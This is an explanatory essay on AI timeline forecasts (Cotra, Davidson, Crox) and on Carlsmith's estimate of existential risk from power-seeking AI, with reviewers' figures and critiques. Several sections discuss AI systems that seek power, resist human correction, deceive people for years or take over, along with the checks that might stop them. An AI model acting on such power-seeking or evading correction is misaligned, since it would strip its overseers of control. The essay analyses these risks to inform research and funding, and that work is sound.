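Cotra (2022) had already given Shah's explanation in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she expected AI to speed up its own development. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. These were her personal probabilities, not results from a new run of the spreadsheet, and she expected them to change again.

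Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the 2050 date. The forecast's inputs are easier to check because several are yearly growth rates that researchers have since measured.

### Cotra's reasons in 2022

The most important change was that Cotra lowered the level of ability she thought AI would need. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research. Two years later she thought it would be enough for AI to do most of the work of machine learning research, because AI that could do this would soon produce AI scientists. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to about one. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

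She had also changed her mind about long training horizons. She had seen little sign that it was getting cheaper to train a model to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, but she now thought the first transformative models could do without that ability. A coding model that learns inefficiently might still speed up AI research a great deal, as long as the work resembles what it was trained on.

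One reader objected that this treats human labour as the main limit on AI research. The reader argued that the recent jumps on two hard benchmarks came from fairly simple techniques and a huge amount of computing power, and that removing the humans would not make the computers faster.

Some developments had pushed Cotra toward a later date. Companies had done less with language models than she would have expected, though this was a few months before ChatGPT came out. The 2022 Chinchilla result also showed that the most efficient training run needs more data than her formula assumed. Readers found this second reason odd, because discovering a better way to train models doesn't stop the old way from working, and so shouldn't make AI harder to build. But Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparing it with the brain, and a model of that size now called for more data. Someone who had started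 from a level of performance would have concluded that AI had become easier to build.

Cotra's list of reasons did not include faster progress in algorithms. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, because Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had reportedly seen newer data suggesting that it doubles every year. Another reader replied that they could find only the Hernandez and Brown study, which Cotra had already used.

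### Davidson's model of the feedback

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) turned the idea of AI speeding up AI research into a full economic model. Davidson kept Cotra's probabilities for how much computation advanced AI would need. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily do all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year.

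The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in any year:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the effective compute of AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests about two. By what he called a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times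 bigger would add about 120 IQ points, and a model ten times bigger needs perhaps 100 times the training compute. Davidson acknowledged that none of this is strong evidence.

He then worked out how fast the world would cross the gap. In his model, investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. Effective compute then grows about fivefold a year while companies devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to their largest training run. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year.

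The feedback comes from a standard way of modelling automation. If AI does half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. The AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but this helps only to a point, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's guess about how severe that bottleneck is, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

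| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest boost to output | Largest boost to output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The boost is modest at first and grows steeply near the end. It applies to research on chips and algorithms as well as to the economy, so the last tasks are automated much faster than the first. Davidson's model also allows for the objection from Cotra's reader that a shortage of computing power for experiments can hold back research on algorithms, however many AI researchers there are.

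A simple calculation that counts only human investment gives about eight years to cross the gap. Adding the delays and complications it ignores raises the estimate to twelve years, and letting AI do part of the research lowers it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges, the median was three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

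Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, while Cotra's model gave 2053 for the same training requirements. His date was earlier partly because he modeled AI speeding up AI research. He also allowed for bigger budgets late in the process and for the possibility of companies getting more out of a model by using more computation to run it.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explained why the length of the takeoff matters as well as its date. A short takeoff leaves less time for clear evidence of danger to appear, and less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. He thought this research would be especially valuable.

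Parts of Davidson's model behave strangely. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder without changing the difficulty of 20 percent automation, the investors wake up about two and a half years sooner. The code spaces out the early milestones in proportion to the gap between those two levels, so making the last tasks harder makes the first ones easier. Davidson gave no reason to think real tasks are related in this way.

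In forecasting AGI, he also kept Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, although most measurements put the doubling time at one to two years. He called this assumption conservative and noted that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer. In the same summary, when he estimated how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI, he wrote that efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

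### What the growth rates turned out to be

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. The table compares the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson assumed with what Epoch AI measured. Cotra's figures are for the years after 2025, and Davidson's are the starting values in the online version of his model.

| Input | Cotra | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4x | 1.9x | about 2.5x |
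| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | almost flat | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Physical computation | 1.9x | 1.9x | 4x to 5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1.3x | about 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.4x to 2.6x | about 2.5x | about 12x |

Longer training runs, which both models left out, account for some of the measured growth in computation.

Alexander's post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives different totals. Its figure for measured growth, 10.7x, is close enough, but it says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x. Cotra's inputs multiply to only about 2.5x, with algorithms doubling in efficiency every two to three years, as Epoch AI lists them. Davidson's growth rate changes over time, from 2.5x to about 5x and back. The essay also gives 3.6x as the measured growth in physical computation, so Alexander probably repeated that figure as the forecast by mistake.

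The difference between 2.5x and 12x yearly growth matters so much because growth compounds. The largest training runs of the early 2020s used about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range for human-level AI was about 10³⁵, a gap of 11 orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to close that gap is 11 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Arrival, starting in 2022 |
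|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (as assumed) | 28 | 2050 |
| 5.7x (only algorithms corrected) | 15 | 2037 |
| 5.2x (only physical computation corrected) | 15 | 2037 |
| 12x (both corrected) | 10 | 2032 |

Faster growth also makes the arguments about nematodes and brains matter less. A tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by two and a half years if growth is 2.5x a year, but by only eleven months if growth is 12x a year.

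On these figures, the assumption about physical computation contributed as much to the error as the one about algorithms. That seems to contradict Alexander, who thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices but badly wrong on algorithms. But the 1.4x for spending applies only after 2025. Before that, Cotra expected the budget for the largest training run to rise from about $1 million to $1 billion in five years, or fourfold a year. At the prices she assumed, $1 billion in 2025 would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

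Actual training runs fit that path fairly well. A steady rise would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and 8 × 10²⁵ in 2024. Crox estimates that GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024) each used about 3 × 10²⁵. Cotra was therefore close on physical computation in those years, which leaves algorithms as the main surprise.

The true rate may be higher than the 3x in the table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. The rate is hard to measure, partly because developers don't always publish how much computation a model took. Crox had to estimate it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from the prices the companies charged for using them. Estimates also depend a lot on which tasks people compare, but the recent ones are all far above 1.3x.

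Alexander also attributes the original mistake to the choice of task. Later work found that apparent progress is about ten times faster on hard tasks, where a lot of room remains, than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Hernandez and Brown studied an easy task, matching a 2012 image classifier. Cotra had guessed that a narrow benchmark like this would show faster progress, not slower.

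Crox's rerun moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. The 2040 date comes from Davidson's best-guess settings, while his 2043 date is the median over many runs. Epoch AI's measured growth rates account for only part of the shift, since on their own they moved the date to late 2034, although Alexander describes the shift as the result of using Epoch AI's numbers.

The rest of the shift came from a guess about how much AI could already do. Crox supposed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model specifies how much more effective FLOP it takes to get from there to 100 percent, so the guess fixes the total requirement at about 2 × 10³², nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and combining it with the earlier change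 gave late 2028. Crox then built scenarios with slower growth in computing and different guesses about automation. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, and he settled on about 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which has turned out to be too soon. He admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was reasonable.

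### Who saw it coming

Alexander credits two early critics of Cotra's report. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its complexity, was mostly a restatement of one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. Alexander never quite understood this objection, since every forecast has background assumptions, and cheaper chips did not turn out to be where the forecast failed. But Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms, the part Cotra had spent the least time on, rested on one paper about image classifiers. He admired her for admitting this but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

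Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also found a flaw in how the model handled uncertainty. Cotra spread her probability over a huge range of training requirements but used single numbers for the halving times of prices and algorithms. The width of her final forecast therefore reflected her uncertainty about biology, but almost none of her uncertainty about how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve.

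In the example above, someone with no more information than Cotra who thought 1.3x and 3x equally likely for algorithms would have put half their probability on 2037 and half on 2050. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

The growth inputs can also move the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces some of the inputs to Cotra's model, including computing prices and spending, with estimates from forecasters with strong track records. The model then gives only about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070.

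### A bad input or a respectable answer

Alexander concludes that a forecaster can do almost everything right and still have one wrong parameter ruin the result. A commenter under his essay suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the answer beforehand, and that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deceit, and suspected that it had also affected Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

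Alexander once had a similar suspicion. When he reviewed Davidson's model in 2023, he noticed that 2043 fit very well with the dates that were popular at the time. But he told the commenter that a close look at Cotra's report had made him less suspicious. He said that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, so she couldn't have chosen a very different number, and that her date would still have been far too late even if she had adjusted the number in the other direction.

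He is right that her evidence did not support 3x a year, which means halving the computation needed in under eight months. Hernandez and Brown's main result was a halving time of 16 months, and the other figures she cited ranged from 13 to 36 months. Hernandez and Brown did find faster progress for some transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and a forecaster looking for reasons to assume faster progress could have cited that.

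Cotra still added about six years by her own judgement. If she had used the 16 months unchanged, the 11 orders of magnitude would have taken about 22 years instead of 28. At the measured rate for algorithms, they would take 15, so the other seven of the 13 years this input added came from the study. She gave her reasons for the adjustment and told readers that some of them would want to adjust in the opposite direction.

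The commenter answered that she'd had plenty of freedom in other parts of the model. Her 2022 update lists about five changes that shorten her timeline, and none of them simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. She had also attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The commenter found it suspicious that such a revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, but granted that it came before the largest shift in opinion, which followed ChatGPT.

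This shows that pressure could have influenced the result, but is weaker evidence that it did, because Cotra and the people around her may have changed their views together for the same good reasons. The commenter agreed that the theory is worryingly hard to disprove. A milder version doesn't require pressure. Cotra's date roughly matched existing estimates from expert surveys and forecasting sites, so she had little reason to recheck the input she had researched least, whereas she probably would have rechecked it if her answer had been 2037.

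The newer date deserves the same suspicion. Alexander notes that Crox's 2030 date "matches the current vibes" and counts this in its favour. The part of the rerun based on measured growth gives 2034. Moving from there to 2030 depends on a guess, which Crox could have set at 1 percent or 10 percent.

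## The 2021 report that put AI catastrophe at 5 percent

At Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra had used, examined how likely transformative AI is to end badly, which forecasts of its arrival don't cover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument for worry into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He wrote that the views were his own and called the estimate "highly-unstable". He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the claims came true.

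### The six premises

Carlsmith argues that an AI that makes plans differs from other dangerous technology because it might try to stop people from correcting it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a capable planner with a faulty goal has a reason to gain power and keep it. The idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means is called *instrumental convergence*.

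His argument is about "APS" ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people. This threshold differs from transformative AI or AGI, so his first probability can't be compared directly with Cotra's.

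Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
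| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first number on his own sense of AI progress, expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's other studies. He didn't argue for it in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. For the second, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. He also thought these abilities might emerge unintentionally as AI gets more sophisticated. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised programs, none of which plans in the relevant sense, might do those jobs just as well.

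He found the third premise much harder to judge. Machine learning searches for systems that perform well, and developers don't directly control or understand the resulting system's objectives. He therefore expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But the premise only concerns the circumstances a system actually encounters, which people can partly control. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and testing should expose many faults unless the system hides them. Companies also have reasons to avoid products that might act against them, such as the threat of lawsuits and regulation.

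If the first three premises are true, developers can build dangerous systems that are tempting to use. Carlsmith expected the least responsible developers to use them first and put pressure on the rest. But he also expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the problem, before anything did a trillion dollars of damage.

The report gives the fifth premise only 40 percent because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. The figure isn't lower because, by the time AI has done that much damage, people have already failed to fix the problem.

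Carlsmith had thought least about the last premise. Someone could reject it if they expected AI systems to build a good future without us, perhaps because they believed all sufficiently intelligent minds come to value the right things. Carlsmith doubted this. He also didn't assume that people should keep power over AI forever. He thought sharing it might turn out to be right, but he wanted people to choose that deliberately.

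### How far the number can move

A reader who is a little more worried about every step could put the premises at 80, 90, 60, 80, 60 and 98 percent. Each figure is at most 20 percentage points higher than Carlsmith's, but the product is about 20 percent, four times his. When Carlsmith tried low and high values himself, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

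The date of arrival has a limited direct effect on the total. Raising the probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070 from 65 to 100 percent increases the total only to 7.9 percent. Earlier dates could still matter indirectly, by leaving less time to solve the technical problem behind premise 3.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He gave no new figures for the premises. Greater confidence about timelines can't account for the whole increase, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one other premise. In an earlier exchange with a reviewer, he had considered raising premise 5, since an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to go further. If only premise 5 changed, it would have to rise from 40 percent to about 78 percent. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*,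 which he prepared in 2023 for an Oxford University Press collection, kept the estimate at "greater than 10%".

All these figures leave out catastrophes caused by people who use obedient AI to do terrible things, or by faulty AI that does damage without seeking power. They also leave out some power-seeking disasters that don't fit the premises, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for those.

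But Carlsmith also had two broader doubts, both of which suggested a lower risk. His scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. The people he discussed AI risk with most were also friends and colleagues who were far more concerned about it than most people are. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but admitted that this was difficult. The second doubt, which he had raised in the report itself, resembles the suspicion Alexander's commenter had about social pressure.

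### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve of them let it publish their answers. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought the risk was far higher than Carlsmith did. His review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), includes Carlsmith's replies. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel gave far lower estimates than Carlsmith, each in his own answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

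The table gives each reviewer's total and three of the premises on which they differed most. Soares answered a shorter version of the argument, and his figure for premise 5 covers everything from the first use of a faulty system to the catastrophe.

| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 (premise 1) | Much harder to make safe (premise 3) | Humanity loses power (premise 5) | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
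| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| *Joe Carlsmith* | *65%* | *40%* | *40%* | *5%* |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
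| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | no answer | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers' median estimate is about 3 percent, not far from Carlsmith's figure, but the highest is almost four million times the lowest. Two reviewers can also reach very different totals without disagreeing wildly on any single premise. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ by a factor of five on premise 3 and by a factor of roughly three or less on each of the others, but the product of Kokotajlo's six answers is more than 100 times Garfinkel's.

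The low totals also have different causes. The software engineer was more worried than Carlsmith about all three premises in the table, but gave premise 4 only a 10 percent chance, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Wallace mostly doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070. He also suspected that anyone who learned how to build one would also learn a good deal about its goals.

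Aschenbrenner thought other powerful agents would keep a misaligned AI in check. He argued that competition restrains China even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. A rogue AI would likewise face rival AI systems, including some that people had told to fight it, and governments could bomb its data centres or cut off its supply of chips. He thought AI could overcome these checks only if one system became vastly more capable very suddenly, or if many different systems deceived people in the same way for years.

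Carlsmith replied that humans keep each other in check too, and no single person has taken over the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to it. If nobody knows how to make APS systems safe, every country's systems will be faulty for the same reason, without any conspiracy between them. He added that a system needs far less computing power to run than to train, so cutting off its chips might come too late. Aschenbrenner's examples do show that power-seeking alone needn't lead to a takeover. But China and its rivals all consist of people with roughly similar abilities, and the disagreement is about what happens when that is no longer true.

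Garfinkel questioned whether Carlsmith's picture of a single planning agent fits the AI that people will build. Thousands of people and many pieces of software produced the International Space Station, and Garfinkel would bet that future science and engineering will still divide the work similarly. If future AI is more like an institution than a mind, comparisons with human psychology become less useful, and keeping people involved at certain points may do more good. Carlsmith agreed with much of this and added that a large system might combine the difficulties of understanding institutions and neural networks.

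Open Philanthropy later funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask 21 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, about the same premises. Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports the results.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
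| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Much harder to make safe | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would be built and would be hard to make safe, but they were much more confident that people would contain the damage. The gap on premise 6 is partly a disagreement about ethics, where a good forecasting record counts for less. Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but didn't change it much, because the forecasters' written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him. He acknowledged that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it.

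### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that was much too low, and he blamed the method for part of the error. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. If they give each step about 50 percent, six steps multiply to 1.6 percent and three steps to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. This is the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which splitting an event into many steps and giving each a cautious probability produces a low overall probability even for a likely event.

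A reviewer has to give six premises an average of about 96 percent each to reach a total of 77 percent, and six answers that high look reckless even if they are correct. Soares noticed some of this effect in his own answers, which came to 77 percent with a three-premise version and 69 percent when he quickly filled in all six. Kokotajlo, who also complained of the fallacy, gave an overall estimate of 65 percent, though his six answers multiply to only 44 percent.

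In theory, conditional probabilities solve the problem, since each premise assumes that the earlier ones have come true. But Soares thought that people don't adjust the later probabilities nearly enough. If the first few steps of an unusual story happen as predicted, they probably share a cause that makes the remaining steps more likely too. For example, if governments and companies are bad at dealing with this kind of danger, the failures that lead to a trillion dollars of damage will tend to continue afterwards.

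Soares also thought disaster could come by more routes than a single chain of premises suggests. Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by restating his argument in positive terms, so that humanity escapes if any of the six premises is false. Soares replied that this only reverses the effect, because assigning cautious odds of 50 percent to each of six ways to escape puts the chance of survival above 98 percent.

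Soares suggested reasoning instead from what survival requires. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that handles it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent. Survival requires all three, so its chance is 22.5 percent. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that giving each condition a cautious probability can produce a low risk estimate or a high one, depending on whether the conditions are for catastrophe or for survival.

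Lifland made a related complaint in his review. Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe happens by a certain date, while Lifland preferred to ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Avoiding one catastrophe doesn't bring humanity to that state if other developers can still cause another.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about warning shots. Soares thought very few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so there might never be a warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He wrote that Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he saw little chance that the world would ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but thought the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were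 instructive too. He expected that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, the backlash would be extreme, possibly including research bans and threats of war.

### Why Carlsmith kept the steps

Carlsmith had discussed the fallacy in his report before Soares's review appeared, and he didn't think it was a reason to stop splitting claims into parts. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. His example for Soares was the prediction that you will win the lottery and, on the next New Year's Day, get hit by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone who judged that prediction as a whole, without noticing the separate coincidences, would greatly overestimate its probability. A person who estimates the risk from AI directly must also combine a view about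 whether AI arrives with one about whether people can control it, but nobody can check the steps.

How an argument should be split therefore depends on which of its claims are separate. Carlsmith thought at least three were: AI will arrive, making it safe will be a real problem, and people will fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. He agreed with Soares that if something such as general incompetence links the steps, anyone making the argument should state it openly.

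He also offered a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. These again multiply to about 5 percent. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. The match is only weak evidence that it didn't, because he was already used to the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

His reply to the argument about many routes was more persuasive. He accepted that some disasters would break one of his premises, but he didn't believe they made up anything close to half the danger. If he is right, including them would less than double his estimate, which would still leave it far below Soares's. None of the three items on the list of things needed to survive is strictly necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.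 Anyone using the list first has to estimate how likely it is that survival depends on all three.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave them a different answer from a single overall guess. Their combined estimate for all six premises was 1 percent, while multiplying the median estimates for each premise gives 0.2 percent. The gap is in the direction Soares would predict. But the median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the product needn't match anyone's view even if nobody has made a mistake.

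*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports that people who discussed a later computer model based on Carlsmith's premises took a middle position. They thought his structure was biased towards optimism, but that a structure in which everything has to go right for humanity to survive would be biased towards pessimism. This seems fair. The fallacy gives a reason to suspect that 5 percent is too low, but it can't show by how much. Soares has to rely on his particular claims about AI to show that, and he and Carlsmith hadn't settled those claims.

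### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thought Carlsmith had greatly overstated the risk. He put the total at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Nearly all of the difference comes from his answers to premises 3 and 5. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for each of those and kept his own numbers for the rest, his total would have been about 0.7 percent.

In his review, he asked for more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Carlsmith needs to show not only that power would be useful for most goals, which is easy to accept, but that AI systems will actually pursue it on a scale that could permanently disempower humanity. Most people could also use more power, but hardly any of them try to overthrow a government, because they would probably fail and have a lot to lose. Levinstein likewise noted in his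 review that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

Other researchers have tried to support the claim with mathematical theorems about which goals make power worth having. Thorstad's 2024 paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. One general difficulty is that a theorem about most possible goals doesn't establish which goals AI systems will have, because developers don't pick goals at random.

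Carlsmith has since conceded part of the point. He wrote that people arguing for AI risk rarely examine how an AI's motives work, or the trade-offs facing an AI that isn't yet powerful enough to be sure of winning. He said his own report had this flaw to some extent. An AI that wants more power may still decide that a takeover isn't worth the risk. That is a good reason to assign lower probabilities to premises 4 and 5, at least for systems that people could still defeat.

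It is a much weaker reason to put premise 3 at 0.1 percent, because a poor argument for a claim doesn't make the odds against it a thousand to one. Thorstad could answer that such a specific story about an unprecedented technology should start with a very low probability, and Carlsmith shared some of that doubt. But a funder would need to be extremely sure of Thorstad's view to act on his total. If it thinks Thorstad is nine times as likely to be right as Carlsmith, its own estimate is 0.1 × 5.1 percent, or about 0.5 percent, with almost all of it coming from Carlsmith's number.

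### Bates on averages

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, looked at what happens when people are unsure about the probabilities themselves. He put questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He dropped the 2070 deadline, so the results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the essay as one of two third-prize winners.

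When Bates multiplied typical answers, he got a risk in the tens of percent, much like people's direct guesses. He then treated the spread of answers to each question as uncertainty about the true probability, and carried that uncertainty through the multiplication. His best estimate fell to 1.6 percent, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

As a simpler example, suppose catastrophe requires three independent steps. Each step has a true probability of either 10 or 90 percent, with both equally likely, and nobody knows which is correct.

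| Steps that are at 10% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 73% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Each step averages 50 percent, so the average risk is 12.5 percent. But the true risk is about 8 percent or less in seven cases out of eight, and below 1 percent in half of all cases, because the total is high only when every step is high. Bates is right that a single average doesn't show this.

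A funder that can't tell which case it is in still faces a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Bates's headline figure depends on a geometric mean, a kind of average that gives very low values much more influence. In this example, a geometric mean of the odds gives only about 3 percent. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what would justify using it to average across different ways the world might be. Another thought it was usually a good way to combine forecasts from equally informed people. But Bates describes his results as a range of possible worlds, and the ordinary average is the relevant one for someone deciding under that uncertainty. This objection doesn't affect his finding that low-risk worlds are more common, but it makes the 1.6 percent hard to defend as the overall chance of catastrophe.

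The result also depends on the steps being independent. If the probabilities of the three steps in the example are always high together or low together, the average risk rises from 12.5 to about 36 percent. Soares had this kind of hidden link in mind. Bates admitted that he had taken the structure of Carlsmith's argument as given. When a commenter said that other structures would probably raise the risk, he answered that some could lower it, but he agreed that the chance of something bad happening because of AI was substantially higher than 1.6 percent. That figure covers only an AI that escapes human control.

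Bates advised funders to spend less effort on estimating the average and more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. He thought the most useful question was whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources from taking over. When asked a version of this question, respondents who didn't call themselves experts gave roughly even odds that people could correct a misbehaving AI, while those who did gave about one in four. Carlsmith's fifth premise addresses much the same question, and his reviewers' estimates for it ranged from well under 1 percent to 95 percent.

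## Prizes for changing a funder's mind, 2022 and 2023

Bates wrote his essay for the second of two contests in which funders offered money to anyone who could change their estimates. The FTX Future Fund had announced the first in September 2022, offering between $15,000 and $1.5 million for winning arguments. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) thought it "really possible" that the fund's concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, that the fund should be even more concerned, or that it was focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and learning which would change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

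### The Future Fund's numbers

| Claim | Fund's probability | Move it this far for $500,000 | Move it this far for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone develops AGI by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

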